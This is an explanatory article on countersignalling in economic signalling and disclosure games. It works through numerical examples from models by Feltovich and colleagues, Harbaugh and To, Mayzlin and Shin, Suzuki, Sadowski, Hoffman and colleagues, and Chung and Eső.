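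Stiglitz's objection undermines the table's rejection of countersignalling at 15% errors, but not at 25%. With 15% errors, a high type breaks away because she expects to keep about 783. Once high types leave the pool, silence earns only 400, so low types start copying medium types. Medium types then have to raise their signal to 300 units, which leaves them with 640 and makes copying high types worthwhile. High types end up sending 1,300 units and keeping 770, slightly less than before they broke away. With 25% errors, the same chain of reactions also leaves them with 770, but that is far better than the 712.5 they started with.

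Zeng responds to Stiglitz by comparing whole equilibria. Roughly, equilibrium A is more "persuasive" than equilibrium B if, for some signal, everyone who sends it in A either prefers A to B or would switch to A once the others had. In games like Spence's, under standard assumptions, one outcome is almost always the most persuasive, and it is the one that gives the highest type the largest payoff.

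Those theorems assume that the receiver sees only the signal, so they don't cover an interviewer who also reads references. If we apply the definition to the example anyway, countersignalling beats separation at error rates of 10% and 15%, where every type prefers it. At 25%, each beats the other, because medium types prefer the signal they send under countersignalling and high types prefer the one they send under separation. Zeng finds similar cycles in other games and doesn't settle which equilibrium will prevail in those cases.

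Another approach is to work out which equilibria players could reach by learning. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) derives a set of equilibria in this way. All of them pass the Intuitive Criterion, but some equilibria that pass it are not in the set. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that people would learn to play an equilibrium, so the case for countersignalling at a 10% error rate is still incomplete.

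### Dearer signals and capped signals

When the school in the interview raised its standards, high types started to signal because medium types had stopped. Feltovich and colleagues say that only a limited increase in cost has this effect, presumably because a large increase would deter high types too.

When senders can choose how much to signal, the effect of a cost increase depends on whose costs rise. In the case with 10% errors, if the cost per unit doubles for everyone, medium types need only 105 units to deter low types, so they still spend 42 and every payoff stays the same. But if only the medium types' cost rises, from 0.2 to 0.25, sending 210 units leaves them with 647.5, less than the 650 they could expect in the pool, and countersignalling breaks down. If applicants then moved to least-cost separation, high types would go from sending nothing to sending 1,100 units, even though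 their own costs hadn't changed.

An upper limit on the signal, such as straight A's for a school student, can rule out full separation but still allow countersignalling. In the original example, separation requires high types to send at least 1,300 units, while countersignalling requires medium types to send only 210. Any cap between those two figures has this effect, though it also allows other kinds of pooling.

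A cap can also help countersignalling pass the Intuitive Criterion. With 25% errors and a cap of 1,000 units, a high type can't send the 1,112.5 she would need to separate, so the countersignalling equilibrium passes. But high types earn 712.5 in that equilibrium, less than they could earn by separating without a cap. The welfare guarantee in Proposition 4 therefore doesn't extend to capped signals.

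### More complicated patterns

High types need not all countersignal. Feltovich and colleagues describe equilibria in which some high types stay silent while others send a signal large enough to identify them, and both do equally well. With 10% errors, for example, half of the high types could send about 1,292 units while the other half stayed silent, and each would end up with about 771. In the job market that Kurlat and Scheuer study, high types can similarly split between getting no education and getting enough to separate fully.

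Feltovich and colleagues argue that medium types won't copy the large signal because it costs them more. In the example, that extra cost isn't always enough to stop them, and the mixed pattern works only if at least about 45% of high types signal. If only a quarter did, those who stayed silent would earn about 796, and the others would earn the same by sending a signal of about 1,042 units. A medium type could copy that signal and keep about 692, more than her usual 656.

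A type above the high types might signal again. Feltovich and colleagues call this "counter-countersignalling" and describe a fourth type for whom the signal is free. In the example, if such people were worth 1,000, they could send 1,900 units, and no one else would gain by copying them. The four types, from lowest to highest, would then send 0, 210, 0 and 1,900 units. With different costs, the fourth type might send the same signal as the medium types instead.

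Under double-crossing preferences, higher types are less willing than lower types to increase a signal that is already large. In a 2022 extension to any finite number of types, Chen and colleagues show that with these preferences and D1, the signal can rise and then fall as type increases, but cannot rise again. They assume that signalling is costly for everyone, so their result doesn't cover a type that signals at no cost. Whether a second rise can occur therefore depends on whether signalling costs remain low for the highest types.

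Feltovich and colleagues also work out an example with continuous types, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The receiver's side information is the true type plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.25, and a signal *s* costs type *q* an amount *s*/*q*³.

In the separating equilibrium, each type chooses the signal at which the reputation gained from a slightly larger signal equals the added cost. If *q̂*(*s*) is the type the receiver infers from *s*, this means d*q̂*/d*s* = 1/*q*³. The inference is correct in equilibrium, so d*s* = *q*³ d*q*, which gives *s* = *q*⁴/4. That signal costs *q*/4, so each type keeps 3*q*/4.

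In the countersignalling equilibrium, only types between about 0.521 and 0.961 send a signal. As type increases, the signal jumps from zero to about 0.018, climbs to about 0.213, and then drops back to zero. Just under 4% of senders countersignal, while 52% send no signal because their types are low.

As a sender's quality increases, the value of silence rises slowly at first, because the receiver knows that most silent senders are of low quality. It rises faster near the top, where the side information makes confusion with low types unlikely. A sender of quality 0.961 who stays silent can expect an estimate of about 0.72, well below her true quality but above that of many senders who signal. She could prove her quality exactly by signalling, but this would reduce her payoff by about 0.24, cancelling the gain from the higher estimate.

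The receiver attributes a signal that no one sends in equilibrium to the type that would send it under separation, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on the receiver assuming the worst about the sender. A sender of type 1 could therefore prove her quality whenever she liked, but she prefers to avoid the cost of the signal.

### Copying people two levels down

Scott Alexander's blog post *Right Is The New Left* (2014), which he labels "very speculative", gives a popular account of countersignalling based on who can be mistaken for whom. He imagines four social classes who all wear white togas. Everyone wants to pass for the class above and avoid being mistaken for the class below, but nobody can pass for a class two levels away.

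The upper class switches to black to stand out. The middle class copies it, and then the lower class copies the middle class. Black no longer distinguishes the upper class from the middle class, so the upper class goes back to white. It now dresses like the underclass, but no one would confuse the two. When this repeats over many levels, bands of black and white move down the social scale like the stripes on a barber's pole.

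The confusion rule resembles the perfect references in the interview, which always distinguished high types from low types but could make a medium type look like either. Unlike in the interview, neither toga colour costs more than the other, and the pattern keeps moving because each class reacts late to the one above. *Right Is The New Left* comes closer to an equilibrium, in which no one wants to change, when it considers the rich deliberately dressing like the poor. That arrangement is more stable because middle-class people who copied the rich would probably look poor.

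With only three types, the level two below the top is also the bottom, so the basic model can't show whether high types are copying the level two below them or the lowest level. *Nuanced and Extreme Countersignaling*, a later post responding to Alexander, separates the two possibilities. In the "nuanced" kind, a person at level *n* imitates level *n* − 2. In the "extreme" kind, people at the very top imitate the very bottom, those slightly lower imitate people slightly above the bottom, and so on. The post says the extreme kind is more common, and gives the example of close friends who trade insults, acting like enemies rather than acquaintances.

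Formal models with many types give some support to the extreme version. In the continuous example, the top 4% behave like the bottom half. In the equilibria that Chen and colleagues construct, the lowest types separate. Among the rest, the highest types pool with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on inwards. Copying the level two below is possible in some cases, such as when a fourth type joins the medium types, but it is not the general rule in these models.

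A reader's comment on *Nuanced and Extreme Countersignaling* proposes that people send ordinary signals by spending resources and countersignals by taking risks. That roughly describes the interview, although medium types there speak up because they would do worse on average by staying silent, not because they dislike risk itself.

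## Models of free, truthful disclosure: when good news looks bad

In the job interview, mentioning good grades was free for medium and high types, but a low type could still lie. If nobody can lie, the interview becomes a disclosure game, and unravelling should lead everyone with good news to reveal it. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) shows that unravelling can fail when the receiver has side information, because revealing good news can then make the sender look worse than keeping quiet.

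In the earlier example of unravelling, each seller's certificate proved exactly what her goods were worth. In this model, a certificate proves only that the sender meets some standard, as a diploma does. An earlier draft, Harbaugh and To's *False Modesty* (2005), gives the example of an instructor deciding whether to mention her PhD to a student. She must decide before she knows what impression of her the student will form for himself during the term.

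### Why a boast attracts suspicion

Suppose instructors' quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every instructor with *q* of at least 2/5 has a PhD. An instructor makes a favourable impression with probability *q* and wants the student's estimate of her quality to be as high as possible.

If no instructor ever mentions a PhD, the student has only his impression to go on. The average quality is 2/3 among instructors who make a favourable impression and 1/3 among the rest. An instructor of quality *q* can therefore expect an estimate of

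*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3.

Now suppose one instructor does mention her PhD, and the student assumes she is the weakest person who could have one. He puts her quality at 2/5, whatever his impression. If she really is the weakest, she could have expected a rating of about 0.467 by keeping quiet, so speaking lowers her expected rating by about 0.067. The best instructor could have expected 0.667, so speaking lowers hers by 0.267. Nobody wants to speak, so universal silence is an equilibrium.

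The instructors' incentives support the student's harsh belief. The weakest instructor with a PhD would mention it if that earned her any estimate above 0.467, while the best would need more than 0.667. Under the D1 test, the student must therefore attribute an unexpected boast to the weakest. His suspicion keeps all the instructors silent, and because they are all silent, the weakest still has the most to gain from boasting. The Intuitive Criterion doesn't restrict his belief, since every instructor with a PhD would mention her degree if that convinced him she was the best.

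This reasoning depends on side information. Without it, every instructor could expect 1/2 from silence, so all those with PhDs would have the same incentive to speak, and the student would have no reason to suspect that a speaker was one of the weakest of them. He would estimate a speaker's quality at 0.7, the average for people with PhDs, so they would all speak.

Harbaugh and To do not settle whether D1 still supports the student's suspicion if he must combine his belief about the speaker with his own impression of her. In this example it does, because any belief that would give a better instructor a reason to speak would also give the weakest instructor one.

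Even very weak side information is enough for universal silence to pass the test. In costly signalling, side information has to outweigh the high types' lower signalling costs, but disclosure here is free. This makes the result general, but it also relies heavily on D1. If impressions were almost uninformative, the best and weakest instructors would have nearly the same incentive to speak, yet under D1 the student would still put a speaker at 0.4 instead of 0.7. Real people would more plausibly draw this inference when the side information is substantial.

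Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, as it always is in this model. If the student expects everyone with a PhD to mention it, a speaker gets an estimate of at least 0.6 and a silent instructor gets at most about 0.27. In this case, the best instructor gains more from speaking than the weakest one with a PhD, by calculation about 0.48 compared with 0.44. Harbaugh and To's general result, that the gain from disclosure falls with quality, applies when some type is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet. It also requires a favourable impression to make more difference when the range of possible qualities is wider. They prove that this holds for many common distributions if the side information is either weak enough or strong enough.

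### When only the best keep quiet

Countersignalling lies between universal silence and full disclosure. To illustrate, Harbaugh and To change the chance of a favourable impression from *q* to *q*³, which makes favourable impressions rare except near the top. In one equilibrium, instructors with *q* between 0.4 and about 0.87 mention their PhDs, while those above 0.87 keep quiet, as do those without one.

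Silence then leads to an estimate of about 0.90 if the student's impression is favourable and 0.24 if it isn't. Speaking leads to an estimate of 0.71 if the impression is favourable and 0.60 if it isn't. The expected estimates below follow from these figures.

| Instructor's quality | Chance of a favourable impression | Expected estimate if she speaks | Expected estimate if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
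| 0.40 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 34% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.87 | 66% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.90 |

About 13% of instructors countersignal, 47% mention their good news and 40% have none to mention. The model itself determines where countersignalling begins, whereas in the three-type model the high types were a fixed group.

Such a cut-off exists whenever universal silence is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each instructor would do worse by speaking. If only instructors just above the standard spoke, speaking would look so bad that the next instructor up would stay silent. If nearly everyone with a PhD spoke, silence would suggest not having one, so the next instructor up would speak too. Between these cases is a cut-off at which an instructor is indifferent between speaking and staying silent.

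Countersignalling can also be possible when universal silence is not an equilibrium. If the standard in this example rises to 0.45, then by calculation the weakest instructor with a PhD can expect only about 0.436 from universal silence, so she would speak even if the student took her for the weakest. Roughly the top tenth of instructors can still countersignal.

### How early behaviour settles the outcome

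All these equilibria can exist in the same market, so it matters where people start. Harbaugh and To imagine a series of periods in which receivers expect senders to behave as they did in the previous period, and senders respond as well as they can to that expectation.

In the first example, where the chance of a favourable impression is *q*, if instructors with *q* between 0.4 and 0.7 initially mention their PhDs, silence looks fairly good because those above 0.7 are silent. Some of the speakers then do better by staying silent too. In the next period only those below 0.64 speak, then those below 0.56, then those below 0.44, and finally nobody. If instructors up to 0.8 or more had spoken at first, silence would have looked worse, and the range of speakers would have grown until everyone with a PhD mentioned it. A countersignalling equilibrium exists at a cut-off of about 0.8, but it is unstable,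 since after a small shift either way, behaviour moves until either everyone with a PhD mentions it or nobody does.

Countersignalling can last in the second example, where the side information is sharper. Starting from the same value of 0.7, the cut-off rises to 0.76 and keeps rising until it settles at about 0.87. It settles there from any starting value between about 0.48 and 0.98. Below that range everyone ends up silent, and above it everyone with a PhD ends up speaking.

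Countersignalling therefore requires stricter conditions than universal silence. It is stable only if the side information is strong enough and early behaviour is neither too modest nor too boastful. Harbaugh and To suggest that different starting points could also explain lasting differences between cultures. For example, professionals in Germany traditionally use their full titles, while doctors in England switch from "Dr" back to "Mr" when they join the Royal College of Surgeons.

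### Standards, grades and reputation

A tougher standard makes silence harder to sustain. In the first example, universal silence is an equilibrium only if the standard is at most 1/2. At a standard of 0.55, the weakest qualifying instructor speaks because she expects about 0.517 from silence and at least 0.55 from speaking. Harbaugh and To show that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium.

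Finer grades have a similar effect. Suppose an A certifies quality of at least 3/5 and a B certifies quality between 2/5 and 3/5. The A is demanding enough that everyone who has one discloses it. A silent instructor must then be below 3/5, so even someone who narrowly missed an A could expect at most about 0.34 from staying silent, if everyone below her stayed silent too. A B is worth at least 0.4, so everyone with a B also discloses it. With a single pass mark at 2/5, there would be no guarantee that everyone who passed would disclose.

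This is the familiar unravelling, but it starts only if the best news is impressive enough. In Harbaugh and To's example, if PhDs are so rare that people with one mention it, people with a master's degree have more reason to mention theirs, and so do people with a bachelor's degree.

The sender's public reputation also matters. Suppose people know that an instructor comes from a group in which low quality is common and high quality rare, with the density of types falling steadily from 2 at the bottom to 0 at the top. If everyone stays silent, an instructor of quality *q* expects 1/4 + *q*/4. With a standard of 2/5, the weakest instructor with a PhD would expect only 0.35 from staying silent, so she discloses her PhD. For this group, universal silence is an equilibrium only if the standard is at most 1/3.

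Good news is thus more likely to go unmentioned when people already expect it. Feltovich and colleagues' theory concerned the sender's private quality, which researchers can rarely observe. But reputation is often public, so researchers can use data on academics' titles and restaurants' hygiene grades to help test this prediction.

Receivers' side information does not by itself make good news look bad. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith study a manager who can disclose news to investors who have private information. The manager discloses only news that is good enough, and more public information can lead to more disclosure.

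### Mandates and tougher certificates

A rule that makes all senders with good news disclose it can help them if they would otherwise stay silent. In the first example, a mandate would raise the expected estimate of the weakest instructor with a PhD from 0.467 to about 0.66, and that of the best from 0.667 to about 0.74. Nobody could interpret a required disclosure as a sign of eagerness. An announcement by a third party, such as a university listing its staff's degrees, has the same advantage.

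A mandate does not suit every sender, though. In the second example, the best instructor can expect 0.80 under universal silence, 0.90 under countersignalling and 0.81 under full disclosure. She would gain slightly if a mandate replaced universal silence but lose if it replaced countersignalling. Instructors without PhDs lose in either case, because they can no longer hide among silent instructors who have PhDs. The student learns more under a mandate, as his average squared error, by calculation, is about 0.053 under universal silence, 0.026 under countersignalling and 0.018 under full disclosure.

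A certifier could set a higher standard instead of requiring disclosure. In the first example, 60% of instructors meet a standard of 0.4, but possibly none of them mentions it. Only 45% meet a standard of 0.55, but all of them mention it. Harbaugh and To therefore argue that tougher standards can increase the number of certificates people disclose. They also suggest setting higher standards for groups that people already expect to do well, because an easy certificate adds too little to their reputation to be worth mentioning. Their model takes quality as given, so it leaves out any effect of the standard on effort.

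Other theorists have found that coarse grades can benefit senders, receivers or the certifier. But according to Harbaugh and To, these benefits may not appear unless disclosure is mandatory, because senders may be reluctant to show a coarse grade.

### Strong firms that wait

*Nondisclosure and Adverse Disclosure as Signals of Firm Value* (Teoh and Hwang, 1991) had already given a different reason for withholding good news. A firm in the model can prove its news but not its underlying strength. The news will become public later, so the firm only decides whether to release it early. In equilibrium, strong and weak firms do opposite things.

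| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firm | Withholds it | Discloses it |
| Weak firm | Discloses it | Withholds it |

The firms in the best position and those in the worst therefore both stay silent. Investors cannot tell them apart until the news comes out, when they can infer that a silent firm with good news is strong.

Harbaugh and To explain that withholding good news hurts a firm temporarily. A strong firm can wait because it is likely to have more good news later. A weak firm is less likely to have more, so it discloses now to get the benefit. The equilibrium therefore depends on how much firms care about their later valuation. It also depends on the assumption that the news affects a firm's payoff directly, as well as through investors' opinions.

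In this model, investors have no side information when the firm decides whether to disclose, but they learn more as time passes. The model reverses the case for mandatory disclosure, because a firm that must release its news immediately can no longer show its strength by waiting. Teoh and Hwang warn that mandates may make it harder for firms to reveal what they cannot prove.

A later model by Aghamolla, Corona and Zheng (2019) produces the three-type pattern more directly. Managers can issue earnings forecasts at no cost, and more able managers forecast more accurately. Managers of medium ability issue forecasts to set themselves apart from the least able, while the most and least able issue none.

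### Advertisements that prompt consumers to search

In the models so far, the receiver gets the further evidence without doing anything. In *Uninformative Advertising as an Invitation to Search*, Mayzlin and Shin (2011) let a consumer decide whether to look for it. They want to explain why advertisements for some good products mention none of the products' strengths.

A product in their model has two attributes, each good or bad. High types are good on both, medium types on one and low types on neither. Advertisements must be truthful and have room for only one attribute, so a high type that advertises an attribute looks like a medium type. Any firm can run a vague advertisement instead. After seeing the advertisement and the price, the consumer can pay to search for more information, such as a review. This information is more likely to be favourable if the product is better.

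In an illustrative example that meets Mayzlin and Shin's conditions, a high type is worth 100 to the consumer, a medium type 50 and a low type nothing. Searching costs 5, and the chance of a favourable review is 90% for a high type, 50% for a medium type and 5% for a low type. High and low types are equally common. High and low types both run vague advertisements and charge 80, while medium types advertise their good attribute and charge 50.

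A consumer who sees a vague advertisement would not pay 80 without more information, because the product is worth only 50 on average. After a favourable review it is worth about 95 on average, so she gains nearly 15 by buying. She has a 47.5% chance of finding such a review, which makes the search worth about 7, more than it costs. So she searches, and buys only if the review is favourable.

High types therefore earn 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average, more than the 50 they would get by advertising an attribute. Medium types would earn only 0.5 × 80 = 40 from a vague advertisement, so they advertise an attribute and earn a certain 50. Low types earn 4. Production and advertising cost the same for every type (nothing, in the basic model), so only the risk of an unfavourable review separates medium types from high ones.

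The result depends on consumers searching, because otherwise a firm with a vague advertisement could not charge as much as 50, and high types would do better to advertise an attribute. The price must be high enough to make searching worthwhile but low enough that a favourable review justifies buying.

Unlike the countersignalling equilibria discussed so far, this one can be the only equilibrium to pass D1. That requires high types to be very likely to get a favourable review and medium types to be unlikely enough to get one. The advertisement must also be too short to list more good attributes than a medium type has, because otherwise high types could use it to prove their quality. If one attribute matters far more than the other, a high type does better to advertise that attribute than to risk a bad review. Mayzlin and Shin study a single firm, so they do not show whether the equilibrium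 would survive competition.

### When silence may go unnoticed

If a seller says nothing, buyers may also never learn that the product exists. *Persuasive Silence* (Suzuki, 2012) models this risk. A buyer searches for good products, perhaps by asking friends, and the better a product is, the more likely she is to find it. The seller can send a free message that makes her aware of his product, but he does not know whether she has already found it. She then compares his product with the best alternative she knows of.

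Suppose the buyer has already found a product herself. She has an 80% chance of choosing it if the seller keeps quiet and a 50% chance if the seller sends a message. If she hasn't found it, she has a 30% chance of choosing it if the seller sends a message and no chance otherwise, because she never learns of it.

A seller whose product the buyer finds 90% of the time then makes a sale 72% of the time if he keeps quiet and 48% of the time if he sends a message. If she finds his product only 20% of the time, the figures are 16% and 34%. With these made-up numbers, sellers keep quiet if the buyer finds their products more than half the time. She can therefore reasonably take a message as a sign that the seller doubted she would hear of his product any other way.

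Suzuki proves that whenever sellers' behaviour in this model reveals anything about quality, sellers above some cut-off stay silent and those below it send messages. He calls this countersignalling, but it differs from the pattern defined earlier because even the worst sellers send messages, so signalling never rises with quality. Harbaugh and To's worst senders are silent because they have nothing to disclose, whereas any of Suzuki's sellers can send a message.

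Such an equilibrium exists if the buyer is unlikely enough to find some of the products that are better than the worst. If she found nearly everything, low-quality sellers could keep quiet too, and she could no longer infer anything about quality from silence. Universal silence is always an equilibrium, but it fails the test that Suzuki uses. An equilibrium fails this test if some group of sellers would gain by deviating when the buyer correctly worked out who they were. Under universal silence, all sellers would gain by making sure that she knew about their products. The equilibrium in which everyone sends a message also fails if a countersignalling equilibrium exists and the buyer is almost certain to find the very best products.

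Silence can also hurt the buyer, since she may miss a good product. When her search rarely finds anything, she is better off if every seller sends a message, even though she then learns nothing about quality from the messages.

Under the model, Suzuki also expects good and bad sellers alike to advertise in two cases. Nobody can recommend a product that has just been launched, so the buyer's chance of finding it may not depend on its quality. And if few people notice an advertisement in the mass media, a message from the seller no longer guarantees that the buyer knows about the product.

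## Other models in which signalling rises and then falls with quality

A survey might find that people of medium ability collect the most certificates, while the most able collect as few as the least able. Side information could explain this pattern, but so could several other mechanisms, some of which don't require it. We could not tell from the survey alone which explanation was correct.

Under side information, employers treat able people without certificates better, on average, than less able people without them, because other evidence favours the able. If employers lost that evidence, the most able would start getting certificates too. Each of the other mechanisms differs from side information on at least one of these points or makes a further prediction.

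### Gains that run out

Side information can make high types less willing than lower types to increase a signal that is already large. Chen and colleagues show that such double-crossing preferences can also have other causes. More generally, a sender can gain only so much by signalling, and more able senders often reach that limit sooner.

One of their examples is a startup founder trying to reach a milestone, such as a working prototype. Her chances depend on her ability, on luck, and on her reputation, which helps her attract money and staff. As an illustration, suppose luck follows a standard normal distribution and a better reputation adds half a unit to her performance. The better reputation would raise the chance of success from 2% to 7% for a founder two units short of the target, from 40% to 60% for one a quarter of a unit short, and from 93% to 98% for one already 1.5 units past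 it. Founders in the middle gain most from a better reputation, even if investors know nothing about them except their signals.

Persisting with a risky project can have the same structure. Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or hopeless. On a sound project, an able person succeeds once a year on average, and a less able person once every two years. At the start, the able person can expect 0.5 successes a year and the less able person 0.25. After two years without success, the able person has more reason to think the project is hopeless, because she would probably have succeeded by now if it were sound. Her expected rate is then about 0.12 successes a year, slightly below the less able person's 0.13. Persisting is therefore more attractive to the able person at first, but less attractive to her than to the less able person after two years without success.

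Chen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions every equilibrium that passes D1 has the general shape described earlier, in which the lowest types separate and the rest pool in pairs. The signal jumps at the threshold between the two groups, because types just above the threshold share a signal with the very best types and so have a much better reputation than types just below it.

The pairs form because two types can share a signal only if they would demand the same extra reputation for signalling slightly more. Otherwise one of them would move to a neighbouring signal. Suppose workers taking the earlier pass-or-fail test have between a 0.1 and a 0.5 chance of passing. At a signal of 8, the weakest and strongest workers would demand the same extra reputation, while a worker with a 0.25 chance would accept a fifth less. No other type would demand the same amount as those two, so no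 other type could join them unless a whole range of types bunched at that signal.

Here, unlike in models with three types, the highest type usually pools with an intermediate type, not with the lowest. Signals above the threshold also tend to differ by small steps, because neighbouring types have similar costs and cannot choose very different signals.

Double crossing doesn't guarantee that signals fall at the top. When Chen and colleagues spread types evenly in the test example and set moderate returns to reputation, the lowest types separate and all the others send the same signal. With much higher returns, everyone can pool. The signal falls at the top only when they make the most able workers scarce, with the density of types declining steadily to zero.

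Unlike the test example, the case of the startup founder includes no side information. Investors there cannot distinguish between two founders who sent the same signal, so they must treat them alike until the results come in. If investors already favour the abler of the two, they must have some other evidence.

### The fear of looking desperate

People often take eagerness as a bad sign, and Sadowski (2016), in *Overeagerness*, gives a reason that requires only one noisy signal. Some applicants are unskilled and useless to the employer. The rest are skilled, with either low or high ability. High-ability applicants are more productive in the job but also have better alternatives outside it. Anyone whose signal turns out very low looks unskilled and has to fall back on their outside alternatives.

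In Sadowski's main example, applicants take a test and the employer marks two randomly chosen answers. Unskilled applicants get everything wrong, while skilled applicants can choose, within limits and at no cost, how accurately to answer.

Suppose low types produce 80 in the job and could earn nothing elsewhere, high types produce 150 and could earn 116 elsewhere, and the two types are equally common. These illustrative numbers meet Sadowski's conditions. In equilibrium, low types answer 75% of questions correctly and high types only 50%.

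| Correct answers out of two | Chance for a low type | Chance for a high type | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 25% | No acceptable offer |
| One | 38% | 50% | 120 |
| Two | 56% | 25% | 80 |

Applicants with a perfect score earn a lower wage than those with a mixed one because most of them are low types. If high types with perfect scores accepted jobs, competing employers would pay about 102, the average productivity of all applicants with that score. But high types can earn 116 elsewhere, so only low types accept, and the wage is 80.

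Low types could answer less accurately and earn 120 more often, but they would also score zero more often and end up with nothing. High types can take that risk because they want the job only at 120. Answering half the questions correctly gives them the best chance of exactly one right answer.

If high types' alternatives were worth less than 115 in this example, they would accept a wage based on average productivity, and there would be another equilibrium in which both skilled types try as hard as they can. But as long as effort is free, high types never try harder than low types in any equilibrium.

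If effort is much less of a burden for high types, the usual pattern can return, with the most able people trying hardest. Sadowski argues that it is not obvious who bears the greater burden, because able people may need less time to prepare for a test but have better uses for that time.

Two observations could distinguish overeagerness from side information. If overeagerness is the explanation, then among applicants who clear the minimum, those with better results should be paid less, even if employers know nothing else about them. High types could also start trying harder if their alternatives got worse, even if employers had learned nothing new.

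Sadowski sees a parallel in a South African field experiment in which Bertrand and colleagues varied the content of a lender's mailed loan offers. Mentioning a mobile-phone giveaway reduced take-up among frequent borrowers but not among infrequent ones. Frequent borrowers probably had other sources of credit and could turn down an offer that seemed suspicious. But the experiment measured only borrowers' reactions, so it cannot show that better lenders avoid giveaways, and Sadowski does not claim that overeagerness explains the result. He also concedes that the model will be hard to test because its effect is difficult to isolate.

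### Hiding a good deed

Countersignalling can explain why someone would not donate for show, but not why she would donate anonymously, spending money on a signal and then hiding it. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) propose the *signal-burying game* to explain this behaviour.

Each sender in the game can send a signal openly, send it but hide it, or send none. Hiding the signal saves no money. The receiver discovers a hidden signal only some of the time, and then also learns that the sender hid it. Selective receivers want only high types as partners, while less selective ones also accept medium types. Low types cannot afford the signal.

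In their simulations, half of the receivers are selective, the signal costs 1, and receivers discover one in three hidden signals. For a high type, a partnership with a selective receiver is worth 12 and one with a less selective receiver is worth 3. For a medium type, either partnership is worth 4. If receivers expect high types to hide their signals and medium types to send theirs openly, selective receivers accept only senders whose hidden signals they discover, and less selective receivers accept anyone whose signal they see.

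| Sender | Net payoff from an open signal | Net payoff from a hidden signal |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | ½ × 4 − 1 = 1 | ⅓ × 4 − 1 ≈ 0.33 |
| High | ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 | ⅓ × (½ × 12 + ½ × 3) − 1 = 1.5 |

Both types therefore do what the receivers expect. A high type who hides her signal loses many of the less selective receivers but gains selective ones, whom she values more. Hiding can also benefit a high type who values all receivers equally, if she is more likely than a medium type to have her true type discovered. That version is closer to the models with side information, because high types are again confident that receivers will learn the truth.

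Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which players tend to imitate successful strategies. Starting with no signals, these populations quickly settled into the burying equilibrium when it was the only one that passed the Intuitive Criterion. When an equilibrium in which both types signal openly also passed, the populations tended to settle into that one instead.

When senders could choose how well to hide their signals, high types hid theirs only as much as needed to keep medium types from doing the same.

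One can distinguish burying from countersignalling by checking whether the best senders did what the signal requires. The bank records of a donor who buried her gift would show it, whereas a countersignaller may have given nothing. Receivers who discover a hidden gift should also think better of the donor than if she had announced it. In the side-information model, other evidence improves their opinion.

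In the burying equilibrium, somebody always boasts, because medium types signal openly. Yet in many settings hardly anyone boasts. People who have just met, for example, rarely list their achievements. *Universal modesty in signal-burying games* (Quillien, 2019) shows that the same game has another equilibrium in which everyone who signals hides their signal.

In Quillien's version of the game, every partnership is worth the same to a sender. In one simulation, 30% of senders are high types, 40% medium and 30% low. A high type's hidden signal is discovered 80% of the time and a medium type's 40%. The 70% of receivers who are selective gain as much from a high type as they lose from anyone else, so they accept a group only if more than half of its members are high types.

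If high and medium types all signalled openly, only 43% of those signals would come from high types, and selective receivers would refuse them. If both types hide their signals, 60% of the discovered ones come from high types, and selective receivers accept them. A medium type then has at least a 40% chance of being accepted if she hides her signal, compared with 30% if she sends it openly, so she hides it too.

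Medium types would lose little by copying high types here, and they do copy them. Receivers still learn something from a discovered signal, because high types are easier to discover.

This equilibrium is not perfectly stable. Since nobody signals openly, selective receivers lose nothing if they start to accept open signals, and once enough of them do, senders stop hiding. In Quillien's simulations these lapses were short, and on average 93% of high types and 87% of medium types hid their signals. If senders sometimes accidentally reveal signals they meant to hide, selective receivers lose by accepting open signals, and the equilibrium becomes stable.

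If everyone is modest, open signalling does not rise and then fall with quality. Modesty among the best is therefore weak evidence for countersignalling unless people of middling quality are less modest.

### Senders who are unsure of themselves

Senders in the models so far know their own quality, but a young artist or the developer of a new drug may have only a rough idea of theirs. Chung and Eső (2007), in *Signalling with Career Concerns*, study senders who must choose between actions that reveal more or less about their quality, both to the market and to themselves. A drug company, for example, can test a product in-house or pay for a more informative trial at a university.

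In their numerical example, a sender is worth 1 if she is productive and 0 if she isn't. Pessimists put their chance of being productive at 1/3, middling senders at 1/2 and optimists at 2/3, and these beliefs are accurate. Half of all senders are middling, and optimists outnumber pessimists by 17 to 7. A revealing action gives the right verdict two times out of three, and an unrevealing one gives no information. After the verdict, the market pays each sender what it expects her to be worth. She can then stay in the profession and earn her true worth, or leave for a certain 0.5.

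In equilibrium, middling senders choose the revealing action, and optimists and pessimists choose the unrevealing one. The market pays about 0.57 to anyone who chooses the unrevealing action, since most of them are optimists. A middling sender earns only 0.5 on average from the revealing action, about 0.07 less. But she can then stay after a good verdict and leave after a bad one, which is worth about 0.08 to her, slightly more than she gives up.

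A verdict would not help the others decide. A bad verdict would lower an optimist's estimate of herself to 1/2, which gives her no reason to leave, and a good verdict would raise a pessimist's estimate only to 1/2. They would also earn less from the revealing action, about 0.52 for optimists and 0.48 for pessimists.

Chung and Eső prove that whenever senders use both actions, those who choose the less revealing one are better on average, though they include both high and low types. A sender who is sure that she is unproductive has nothing to learn and prefers not to be evaluated. So whenever the choice conveys any information in this model, it is non-monotonic in quality. With side information, by contrast, ordinary separation is always possible.

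If this model is right, middling senders should change course after bad results more often than optimists do, and they should have no reason to choose the revealing action if they have already received reliable feedback in private. Under side information, middling senders already know their quality and signal only to persuade others.

### Better uses for the time

The most able people may also skip education because it offers them too little. Hvide (2003), in *Education and the Allocation of Talent*, models education as a way for workers to learn how able they are. According to Chung and Eső's summary, when workers already have some private information about their ability, the least able go straight into jobs with a flat wage, the most able go straight into jobs that reward talent, and those in between study first to find out which kind of job suits them.

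The most and least able do not pool here, because they choose different jobs. The pattern can also arise without private information. According to Hvide's *Signalling and Self-Insight in the Job Market*, if firms and workers are equally uncertain about ability, the only equilibrium still has the mediocre studying while the most and least able skip education, and this outcome is efficient. So if very able people leave school early, that is not by itself evidence of signalling.

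One could test this explanation by offering the most able people a qualification that takes none of their time. If they had only been saving time, they would have no reason to refuse it, but a countersignaller would still have one.

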